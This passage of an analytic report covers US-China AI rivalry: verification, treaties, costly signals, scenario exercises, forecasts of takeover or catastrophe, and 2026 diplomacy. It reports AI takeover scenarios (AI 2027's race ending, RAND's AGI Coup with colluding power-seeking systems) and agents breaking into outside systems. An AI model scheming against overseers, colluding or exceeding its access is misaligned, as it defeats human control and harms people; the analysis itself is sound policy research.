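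New technology might ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would show each side that the other is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make this possible, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares each of the IAEA's methods with what AI would require. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls on governments to support the development of such tools so that the two countries can slow automated AI research without relying on naive trust. In the late Cold War, better ways to verify missiles similarly helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

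### Cheating and punishment

Imperfect verification can be sufficient, because a government that would rather halt than race needs only enough confidence that its rival has halted too. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent sure that its rival will. The payoffs are illustrative, and ones that favour restraint less give higher thresholds, such as the 81 per cent in an earlier example.

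Even fallible inspections can greatly raise confidence that a rival is complying. Suppose Washington is 70 per cent sure that Beijing is complying, and inspectors would discover a secret project 80 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, Washington should be about 92 per cent sure, which is above the 81 per cent threshold. If inspectors would discover only 20 per cent of secret projects, finding nothing would raise its confidence only to about 74 per cent.

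Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement would need strong enforcement, since leaders who understood the dangers of a race would not want to restart one. They contrast this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and allows members to disrupt a project to build superintelligence if necessary. A treaty text quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* would require each member to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against development in countries that had not joined.

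The two superpowers acting together could probably force a smaller country to stop, but either would have much more trouble forcing the other to. Sanctions might not change the mind of a government that expected to control superintelligence within months, and an attack on its data centres could start a war. The main penalty for breaking an agreement would be that the other superpower resumed its own programme.

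That penalty works only if enough time remains, as in the many-round model by Abraham and colleagues. Suppose a country takes six months to detect its rival's secret project. It then has two and a half years to respond if the project needed three years from the start, but no time if the project needed only six months. A moratorium would therefore be more stable if it began while both countries were still far from superintelligence. But the earlier they stop, the more useful AI they give up and the less evidence of danger their leaders have.

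### Promising not to dominate

A state that expects to win could also try to reassure its rivals without a treaty. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might do this through a strategy of restraint. The worst outcome rivals fear is what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which the United States uses powerful AI to threaten their survival as countries. Under restraint, the United States would try to show in advance that it would not trample anyone, even if it became able to. The race would still have a leader, but the other countries would keep their independence. The strategy serves American interests because it makes rivals less likely to launch a preventive attack.

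Such a promise has two problems. The *power-shift problem*, a version of Powell's commitment problem, is that a penalty that looks large today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. The *type-shift problem* is that intentions change. A new president may want different things, and a president who makes the promise sincerely may feel differently once domination is possible.

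Governments can try to make their promises believable by sending costly signals, which are actions whose drawbacks would deter an insincere government. Patell and Guest examine four kinds.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would also pay |
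| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would also pay |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | The assets may be worth less than domination |

The troops and the base are examples from ordinary crises, in which states want to show that they will fight. Sunk and instalment costs are poor proof of restraint because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack on itself. The aggressive state would accept these costs, wait until it was dominant and then break its word.

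In the basic version of Patell and Guest's model, a pledge can reassure a rival only if breaking it would hurt an aggressive United States at least as much as domination would benefit it. If such a government values domination at 100 and would lose 10 from a ruined reputation, its pledge doesn't reassure the rival. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

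A more reliable approach, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*, would make trampling difficult or impossible. The United States might build AI that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuses to help attack another country even when its operators order it to. Engineers do not yet know how to make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that no unrestricted system existed in secret. An approved system might still help build an unrestricted successor, or invent a civilian technology that the armed forces could use as a weapon.

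Less ambitious measures could begin sooner. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Congress could demand more control over first strikes and covert operations, but it would need to draft the laws carefully. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI systems might not meet that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

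Patell and Guest also describe three speculative mechanisms:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.
- **Active shields.** Weapons would work only in response to an attack, or would switch off inside a rival's territory. Each side would have a reason to look for ways to fool them.
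- **Automatic degradation.** Evidence of an American first strike would lock or destroy important American assets. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had a similar structure, because a complaint brought back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

They are more hopeful about ordinary assurances because real governments are uncertain. Suppose China regards being trampled as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 60. If China is certain that the United States will become dominant, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it would then trample China, the expected loss from waiting is 80. China would prefer war unless American assurances brought that chance below 60 per cent. If China sees only an even chance that the United States will become dominant,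 the expected loss from waiting is 40 and China has no reason to attack. Modest assurances then only have to keep that loss from rising. The assurances may not need to last for ever, because China might expect to catch up.

Fearon's doubts about AI defeating a nuclear deterrent therefore make promises of restraint easier to believe. But a breakthrough could remove those doubts, so assurances would be weakest when the danger of an attack was greatest. Some assurances could also cause alarm. New rules for AI-designed weapons, for instance, might suggest that the United States was close to having such weapons.

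Assurances from Washington would need to cover American companies too. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw the Go program AlphaGo as part of American state power, even though a private firm built it. Regular talks, such as the dialogue the two governments agreed to open in 2026, would let each side renew its assurances and check whether the other believed them.

### Surviving the transition

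The two plans for protecting the AI industry, Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium and Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout, require less trust than a treaty, and neither would limit how far AI can develop.

Mazarr expects gradual progress partly because many discoveries will need years of testing and manufacturing before they change the balance of power. In the meantime he expects a series of separate dangers, such as engineered diseases, attacks on power grids and AI systems that cause harm on their own. Most of these threaten both superpowers, so the two could cooperate on some. He also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with visible restraint, so that other countries do not fear it will subjugate them.

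Mazarr's plan works best if China also promises not to attack AI programmes. Frelinger and Mueller describe a strategy that the United States could largely carry out alone. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and want to keep as many long-term options as possible open for American leaders.

But in his paper for the Perry World House collection, Mueller notes that a state cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible and also leave it exposed to prove that its intentions are peaceful. The escrow proposal would put American chips within another country's reach, whereas AGI Rideout would make the industry harder to damage. A government might also mistake a rival's new defences against AI weapons for preparations to fight. Mueller favours measures that protect one side without threatening the other, such as better ways to identify who carried out a covert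 attack.

Resilience offers much less protection against loss of control, although Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control. Only an agreement that held back development would give researchers more time. But resilience could help keep the peace during the five years that Harack and colleagues think engineers would need to develop serious verification, as long as nobody built superintelligence first.

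## What scenarios, war games and forecasts suggest

Treaties, promises of restraint and well-protected AI industries would all have to work while AI was improving quickly and governments were under pressure. Nobody can observe that situation yet, so researchers study it through scenarios, war games and forecasts.

Writing a scenario, or a story about the future, tests whether each step could plausibly lead to the next. A war game shows what people choose when they are short of time and their rivals are reacting to them. A forecast turns an opinion into a number that others can compare with their own and later check against events. None of the three measures how likely an ending is. The number of scenarios that end in war, for example, shows only how often writers thought war was worth describing.

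### Two sets of scenarios

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (RAND, 2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight futures. They drafted a set, discussed it in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers, and revised it. They chose the futures for the size of their consequences rather than their likelihood, and assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. The futures differ in whether one actor leads or several are close together, and in who gains power as a result.

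| Result | Several actors close together | One actor in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, finished another set of scenarios in April 2025. *The future of AI* has five scenarios, each with two endings.

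| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI reaches technical limits | Cheap, useful AI spreads widely | Criminals use open models for a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI: a few companies sell capable agents | Digital workers drive economic growth | The companies become too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy: a major AI incident slows development | Progress continues under control | Competition undermines the pause |
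| Arms Race: the superpowers back national projects | War, with an invasion of Taiwan | A long stand-off |
| Takeoff: AI research accelerates sharply | Humans lose control | Developers in many countries share the frontier |

To build these scenarios, CFG listed 25 factors that might shape AI's future and cut them to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. One was whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and another was whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Each factor could be true or false, which gives 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It then revised the stories with the help of 20 outside experts, none recruited from the AI industry.

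### Whether it matters how many actors lead

Pavel and colleagues conclude that the degree of centralisation in AGI development is perhaps the most important factor in who gains from the technology. An actor with a clear lead can decide who else gets it. In one of their scenarios, The New '90s, American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government, and other countries are more than a year behind in building it and years behind in using it. In another, Authoritarian Advantage, China gains influence abroad by offering surveillance systems and access to computing, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States at home.

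Advantages are smaller and easier to lose if several actors build AGI at about the same time. In the democratic coalition scenario, the United States and its allies stay ahead by adopting AGI quickly and restricting their rivals' access to chips. In the Cold War 2 scenario, each superpower tries to deny the other what it needs, but both end up with roughly equal AGI. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for China because the United States loses the edge it has today.

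Centralisation therefore has a clearer effect on how much one side can win than on which side wins. Who wins also depends heavily on other assumptions, such as the cost of AGI. Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier both have several developers, but in Cold War 2, AGI is so expensive that only large firms and states can build it, and the superpowers dominate. In The Wild Frontier, it is cheap, so criminals and political radicals can have it too, and every government loses power.

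Two of the four single-leader scenarios also fit that label loosely. In The AGI Coup, several companies race one another. In Authoritarian Advantage, China succeeds because AGI suits authoritarian rule and because China puts it to use faster, whether or not other countries also have AGI.

The experts Pavel and colleagues interviewed thought that governments could influence centralisation through export controls, rules on who may do AI research and funding decisions. But the same policy can lead to very different endings. Export controls help the United States stay ahead in The New '90s, while in Mushroom Cloud Computing, losing access to advanced chips is one reason China fears permanent decline and considers using force.

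CFG's Big AI scenario raises the possibility that a handful of companies could control AI so completely that no government could challenge them. One state's companies might then win the race without the state itself gaining control, an outcome that tends to be missing from discussions of a race between states.

### What separates a halt from a war

Diplomacy and Arms Race follow almost the same technical path until 2027. In both, CFG assumes that the computing power of the largest training run at first grows 3.25-fold a year. The scenarios then diverge because a major AI incident slows development in Diplomacy, while in Arms Race a government-backed training run produces a noticeable leap in AI's ability to do AI research. If CFG is right that the same technology could lead to either path, we cannot predict from measurements of AI progress alone whether to expect a treaty or a war.

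The Corked Bottle also starts with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. The United States and China sign a treaty that restricts AGI and lets international monitors into their data centres. Both secretly keep funding work on powerful AI, though at a slower pace than before. Inspections are patchy, so each side watches for unexplained scientific breakthroughs or economic growth that might show that the other is cheating.

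Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, but the story also fits a trust dilemma, because both governments in it seriously fear an accident. If it is a trust dilemma, better inspections could turn an unstable halt into a lasting one.

The superpowers did not respond to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face with a moratorium, so scaring governments into a treaty would probably take a worse incident.

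CFG's researchers first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Some of the experts thought that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry, so CFG added that as a second ending. This suggests that informed people disagree about whether a race leads to war, though it does not show which view is right.

In their scenario Mushroom Cloud Computing, Pavel and colleagues compare China's motives with Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when American sanctions convinced Japanese leaders that war was better than decline. They acknowledge that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close global economic ties. The scenario stops with China threatening Taiwan, before any war has destroyed an AI programme, so it illustrates why a war might start but not whether the war would end the race. They also note that an attack on key parts of the AI industry might fail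 to stop a rival from building AGI.

### The decision in AI 2027

Five writers, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. They wrote the scenario in chronological order until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. The first ending they completed depicts a disaster, and they added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

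The two endings depend on one decision. Researchers at the leading American company find evidence that its most advanced AI is working against them, while China is close behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system. In the "race" ending, they keep using it, and its successors eventually take over and kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, they restrict it and build a system that is easier to supervise, and the United States keeps control of its AI and its lead over China.

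The slowdown ending of AI 2027 still results in dominance. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay about how the transition to superintelligence might end, groups it with futures in which one nation controls what happens next. AI 2027 therefore includes two of the three outcomes that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts for a race without an agreement, but not the third, a great-power war.

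The comparison shows how much could depend on a few people acting on uncertain evidence. But slowing down leads to the hopeful ending only if engineers use the extra time to build a controllable system. If they could not do so in a few months, the committee would face the same decision again with China even closer.

OpenAI faced a milder version of this decision before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it risked losing customers rather than a contest with a foreign power.

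The AGI Coup describes a similar loss of control in more general terms. AI systems seek power, human supervision fails, and the systems work together well enough to take over. Pavel and colleagues said in 2025 that this scenario assumed collusion on a larger scale than research had shown. The Hugging Face attack has since made cooperation between misbehaving systems more plausible, but to take over, they would also have to overcome the people trying to shut them down.

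### What games can add

A scenario's author decides what everyone in the story does, whereas players in a game can do things its designer never considered. This is why AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main actors, as well as on comments from more than 100 people.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises called Day After AGI. Participants receive a scenario in which an immediate crisis for American security or prosperity also suggests that transformative AI may be approaching. A facilitator playing the US National Security Advisor then leads a discussion of what the crisis means.

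This design can show whether advisers recognize that a technical development matters while they are busy with an emergency. But an exercise built around an American adviser is less informative about what Chinese leaders would do.

A game with teams for both governments can cover how they interact, but the outcome depends heavily on who plays. A cautious person in China's role might accept American dominance that real Chinese leaders would fight to prevent. Organisers can partly deal with this by running many sessions and changing one thing at a time. They might tell the American team in some sessions to regard loss of control as unacceptable, and give the Chinese team the same instruction in others. If most of the first group ended in a treaty and most of the second did not, that would suggest it matters which government fears loss of control.

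Even a pattern that appears in many war-game sessions is limited evidence of how a real race would go. The designers decide how quickly AI improves and whether an attack on a data centre would work, so a game cannot test those assumptions. Players also know that nobody will die if they lose, so they may take more risks than real leaders would.

### One attempt at probabilities

CFG chose not to assign likelihoods to its scenarios because it wanted policymakers to think about every path. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a policy workshop, similarly urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. But preparing for everything is expensive, and a government with a limited budget needs some idea of which dangers are most likely.

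*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives explicit figures. It divides the future into three stable outcomes. In a *unipolar* outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and controls the future. In a *multipolar* outcome, no nation has such an advantage through at least the end of this century. In an *existential catastrophe*, humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

The author first estimates what the leading project will attempt, and then how likely each attempt is to avoid catastrophe:

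- There is a two-thirds chance that the leading project attempts dominance, and a one-quarter chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe. The chance of a unipolar outcome is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17 per cent.
- There is a one-third chance that it attempts a multipolar outcome, and a three-quarters chance that this avoids catastrophe. The chance of a multipolar outcome is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 per cent.
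- The remaining 7/12, or about 58 per cent, is the chance of catastrophe.

Attempts at dominance account for 50 of those 58 percentage points because they are more common and more dangerous in this estimate. The next table shows the effect of halving one input and leaving the others unchanged. Halving the chance that the leading project attempts dominance raises the chance of a multipolar attempt to two-thirds, since the two chances must add up to one.

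| Change | Unipolar | Multipolar | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| Dominance is half as likely to be the aim (1/3) | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| An attempt at dominance is half as likely to avoid catastrophe (1/8) | 8% | 25% | 67% |
| A multipolar attempt is half as likely to avoid catastrophe (3/8) | 17% | 12.5% | 71% |

Persuading states to cooperate would cut the risk of catastrophe by the 16 percentage points in the second row only if cooperation itself makes the attempt safer. States might be more likely to cooperate when AI progresses slowly or its dangers are obvious, and the risk would be lower in those cases anyway. Persuading a reluctant government to cooperate in a fast, secretive race might then reduce the risk by much less.

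All four inputs are one author's judgement and are not based on data. The three outcomes add up to 100 per cent partly because the author treats some other endings as interruptions. A moratorium or a stand-off based on sabotage might delay superintelligence by a few decades at most. A nuclear war might set civilisation back by decades or centuries, after which humanity would probably face the same choice again. The author considers it very unlikely that nobody ever builds superintelligence.

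A reader who thinks war or a technical plateau could end the race for good can add those endings. If their combined chance were 20 per cent, and the original figures applied to the other 80 per cent, the chances would be about 13 per cent for a unipolar outcome, 20 per cent for a multipolar one and 47 per cent for catastrophe.

We should not read the first two outcomes as successes either. The author warns that a unipolar outcome would give a few people power over everyone else, which could lead to permanent authoritarian rule. The multipolar outcome covers futures as different as a shared project run by the nuclear powers and a winner that voluntarily gives up its advantage.

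The timing is also uncertain. The author sees an even chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by Pavel and colleagues, put even odds on machines being able to do all human tasks by 2047. These are different milestones, but the gap between the dates affects whether verification could be ready in time. If it needs five years of development, as Harack and colleagues think, there is almost no time to develop it by the earlier date but plenty by the later one.

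### Which endings the exercises leave out

The table compares the four exercises that reach identifiable endings.

| Endpoint | Pavel and colleagues | CFG | AI 2027 | *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state's dominance | The New '90s, Authoritarian Advantage | Companies dominate in one Big AI ending | Slowdown ending | 17% |
| Loss of control | The AGI Coup | One Takeoff ending | Race ending | Most of the 58% for catastrophe |
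| Great-power war | Mushroom Cloud Computing | One Arms Race ending | Not an ending | A delay |
| A lasting balance | Cold War 2, though unstable | The other Arms Race ending | Not an ending | Part of the 25% for multipolar |
| A halt or joint project | The Corked Bottle | Diplomacy | Not an ending | A halt is a delay; a joint project is part of the 25% |
| A plateau | Ruled out by assumption | Plateau | Not an ending | Very unlikely |

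The six endpoints do not cover every scenario either. In The Wild Frontier, AGI spreads to so many states, companies and criminals that no government can manage the results, and the race between the superpowers might stop mattering.

Some endings are missing because of the researchers' methods. CFG discarded every combination in which the superpowers race but AI cannot automate AI research, reasoning that governments would not treat AI as a security priority without rapid gains. This rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations, including an ending that history makes plausible, in which governments spend heavily on a race and progress then stalls. Japan's Fifth-Generation project prompted similar spending in the 1980s, on a smaller scale. A stalled race might leave the superpowers with large military AI programmes and deep suspicion of each other. That world would be more dangerous than CFG's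 Plateau scenario, in which talk of an arms race has faded by 2027.

CFG also considered including decisive strategic advantage, which it defined as AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, among its nine main factors. It left this out because superintelligence seemed likely to provide such an advantage anyway. Covering Fearon's argument that a nuclear deterrent could survive superintelligence would therefore require a separate scenario.

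Agreement between the exercises is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people influenced several of them. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, were among CFG's experts. Jeff Alstott of RAND was another, and Pavel and colleagues thank him for his support.

Scenarios also go out of date quickly. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) described four futures, each with a different group controlling AI: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations or an international consortium. The experts consulted for the paper agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance. Less than two years later, CFG rewrote one of its endings because DeepSeek and Alibaba had released competitive models.

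In CFG's Plateau scenario, progress flattens during 2026 because AI companies run short of good data and money. METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up instead. Progress could still flatten later, but by then the superpowers would have much more capable systems than CFG imagined.

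## How the United States and China have behaved so far

Speeches are weaker evidence of a government's intentions than budgets, trade rules and agreements, because a leader can promise to win the AI race without changing anything. The United States and China clearly both want to lead in AI. Racing to superintelligence is more extreme, because it means making large sacrifices to build it before the rival does.

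### What American leaders say

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote its recommendation of a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission only advises Congress, so its report shows that the idea had reached Washington, but not that the government had adopted it.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is better evidence because it was the president's own policy. Trump wrote in the foreword that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the plan never mentions AGI or the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. It focuses on energy, data centres, chip factories and lighter regulation, and it encourages American companies to release open models so that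 the world does not come to rely on Chinese ones. It also warns that experts understand frontier AI poorly, and it tells agencies to prioritise research on controlling it.

Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen". The plan therefore describes a race for industry, markets and military technology, which a government could compete in without believing in superintelligence.

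Trump held to this position when calls for a slowdown grew in September 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When he met Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, VOA reports, he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", using his administration's name for AI in general. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

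On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so it could make companies more careful but would not stop one that wanted to go faster.

### American money and chips

American spending on AI is already on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but most of the money is private. TIME calculates that five American companies spend the equivalent of a dozen Manhattan Projects a year on data centres. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who thought in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI might exceed the military research budget of nearly every country.

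The US government has sometimes weakened its own AI expertise. In early 2025, according to Rendall and colleagues, it dismissed most of the federal employees who worked on AI because a cost-cutting drive targeted recently hired officials. It would presumably have kept them if it had been preparing a national sprint.

Export controls are a stricter test of whether a state is racing. A state that expected the first superintelligence to decide the world's future would be foolish to sell its rival the means to build one. Yet the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls, and it allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing.

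US chip export policy has since become stricter. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is still the best one China can buy with a licence. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that the new rules led South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers to suspend some shipments to China.

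These changes do not clearly reflect a single strategy. The new rules followed a scandal at Nvidia over an alleged Chinese spy and alleged chip smuggling, and the Treasury and Commerce departments had disagreed about how strict to be. Selling older chips can also be part of a plan to stay ahead, because it earns money for American firms and may keep Chinese developers dependent on them. The sales are therefore good evidence that the United States is not in an all-out race, though they do little to rule out a determined effort to keep its lead.

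### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger claim that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if fear of China keeps regulation light.

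After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist told the White House that the American lead was narrowing and urged it to cut regulation. He had an interest in saying so, but the gap in public ratings between the two countries' models really is small.

China's chip purchases also suggest that it is not sprinting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry. Accepting a slower start in return for independence from foreign suppliers makes sense in a long contest, but a government that expected the race to end within a year or two would probably buy every useful chip it could get.

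Bessent has an interest in reporting low sales, because they make his government's licensing policy look harmless. Chinese companies may also have needed fewer H200s because they could rent better chips abroad, at least until the November rules.

Some evidence points the other way. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence whose final stage is AI that improves itself and surpasses people. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The November 2026 article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* also raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, though as a warning.

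Company plans may reveal more about the state in China than in the United States. Segal writes that the Communist Party commands its relationship with companies, setting long-term strategy and directing private effort towards the government's goals. A policy called military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. If Alibaba is openly pursuing superintelligence, Beijing at least tolerates it. But tolerating a company's ambition is a much smaller commitment than reorganising the economy around it, and Segal notes that companies and the state do not always share the same interests.

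Chinese officials mostly speak of cooperation. Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Minh Phương's *Trung Quốc* (2026) reports that six days earlier Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for wider cooperation on AI and objected to stretching the idea of national security too far, presumably with export controls in mind, among other things. China has fewer advanced chips, so it would gain from looser controls or a slower American programme whether or not it feared superintelligence. Its support for cooperation therefore does not show how much it fears losing control.

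### Pressure to slow down from inside the industry

The strongest pressure to slow down has come from people who build AI. Employees called for a slowdown in a letter in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, but no company can take the other two steps alone.

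Both companies also paused some of their work after their agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and in September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The companies gave up research time for these pauses, which makes them more convincing evidence of restraint than an essay. But METR found that progress at Anthropic still sped up over the year.

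Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning on 22 November. VOA quotes him as saying it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

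Restraint by a company reassures a foreign rival much less than restraint by a state. A company can resume whenever it likes, and it cannot make its competitors pause. If OpenAI stopped training, Chinese officials would still have to consider Google, Anthropic, Meta and any government project they could not see. In Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk far less than a common rule does.

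They would also have to ask whether Washington would let a company stay out of a race it considered vital. A dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 gives them reason to doubt it would. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Segal thinks the apparent aim was to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms. US forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran at the time.

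The same dispute shows that American companies can resist their government, at least for a while. Chinese companies are less able to resist theirs, so a pause by all the leading Chinese laboratories would probably be the Party's decision. Foreign governments would still need a way to check that the pause was real.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the dialogue was part of the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultation (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The leaders' summit later that month gave the dialogue formal status. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of what they agreed.

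| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency contact | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese accounts of the talks are almost identical apart from the name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. The American name makes the talks sound like an attempt to end the race to superintelligence, but their announced subject is much broader and their aims are more modest.

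Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to find ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also said Americans should have no illusions about the countries' differences.

The most concrete promise between the United States and China is a direct line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. It could prevent misunderstandings, such as China mistaking an escaped American AI agent for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

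In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. One likely example is an agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

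The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 wanted the November talks to go further. Its preview, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed a shared definition of "major risk", deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. It also called for more countries to have a say. Shared definitions would be useful for a later treaty, because two governments can't ban dangerous AI behaviour until they agree on what it is. But neither the American aims nor these proposals include a limit on computing power or capability.

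Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. That could reduce the danger of automated systems starting a war, but he did not say what counts as major, and an army could automate many smaller decisions without breaking the rule. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding.

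An unwritten understanding depends heavily on the people who made it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office.

The United States and China discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit, but their next formal dialogue on it was scheduled separately. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, gave the date as 27 November and said that Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri published in Caixin on 24 November, described the exchange as due that month and suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the 27 November meeting took place.

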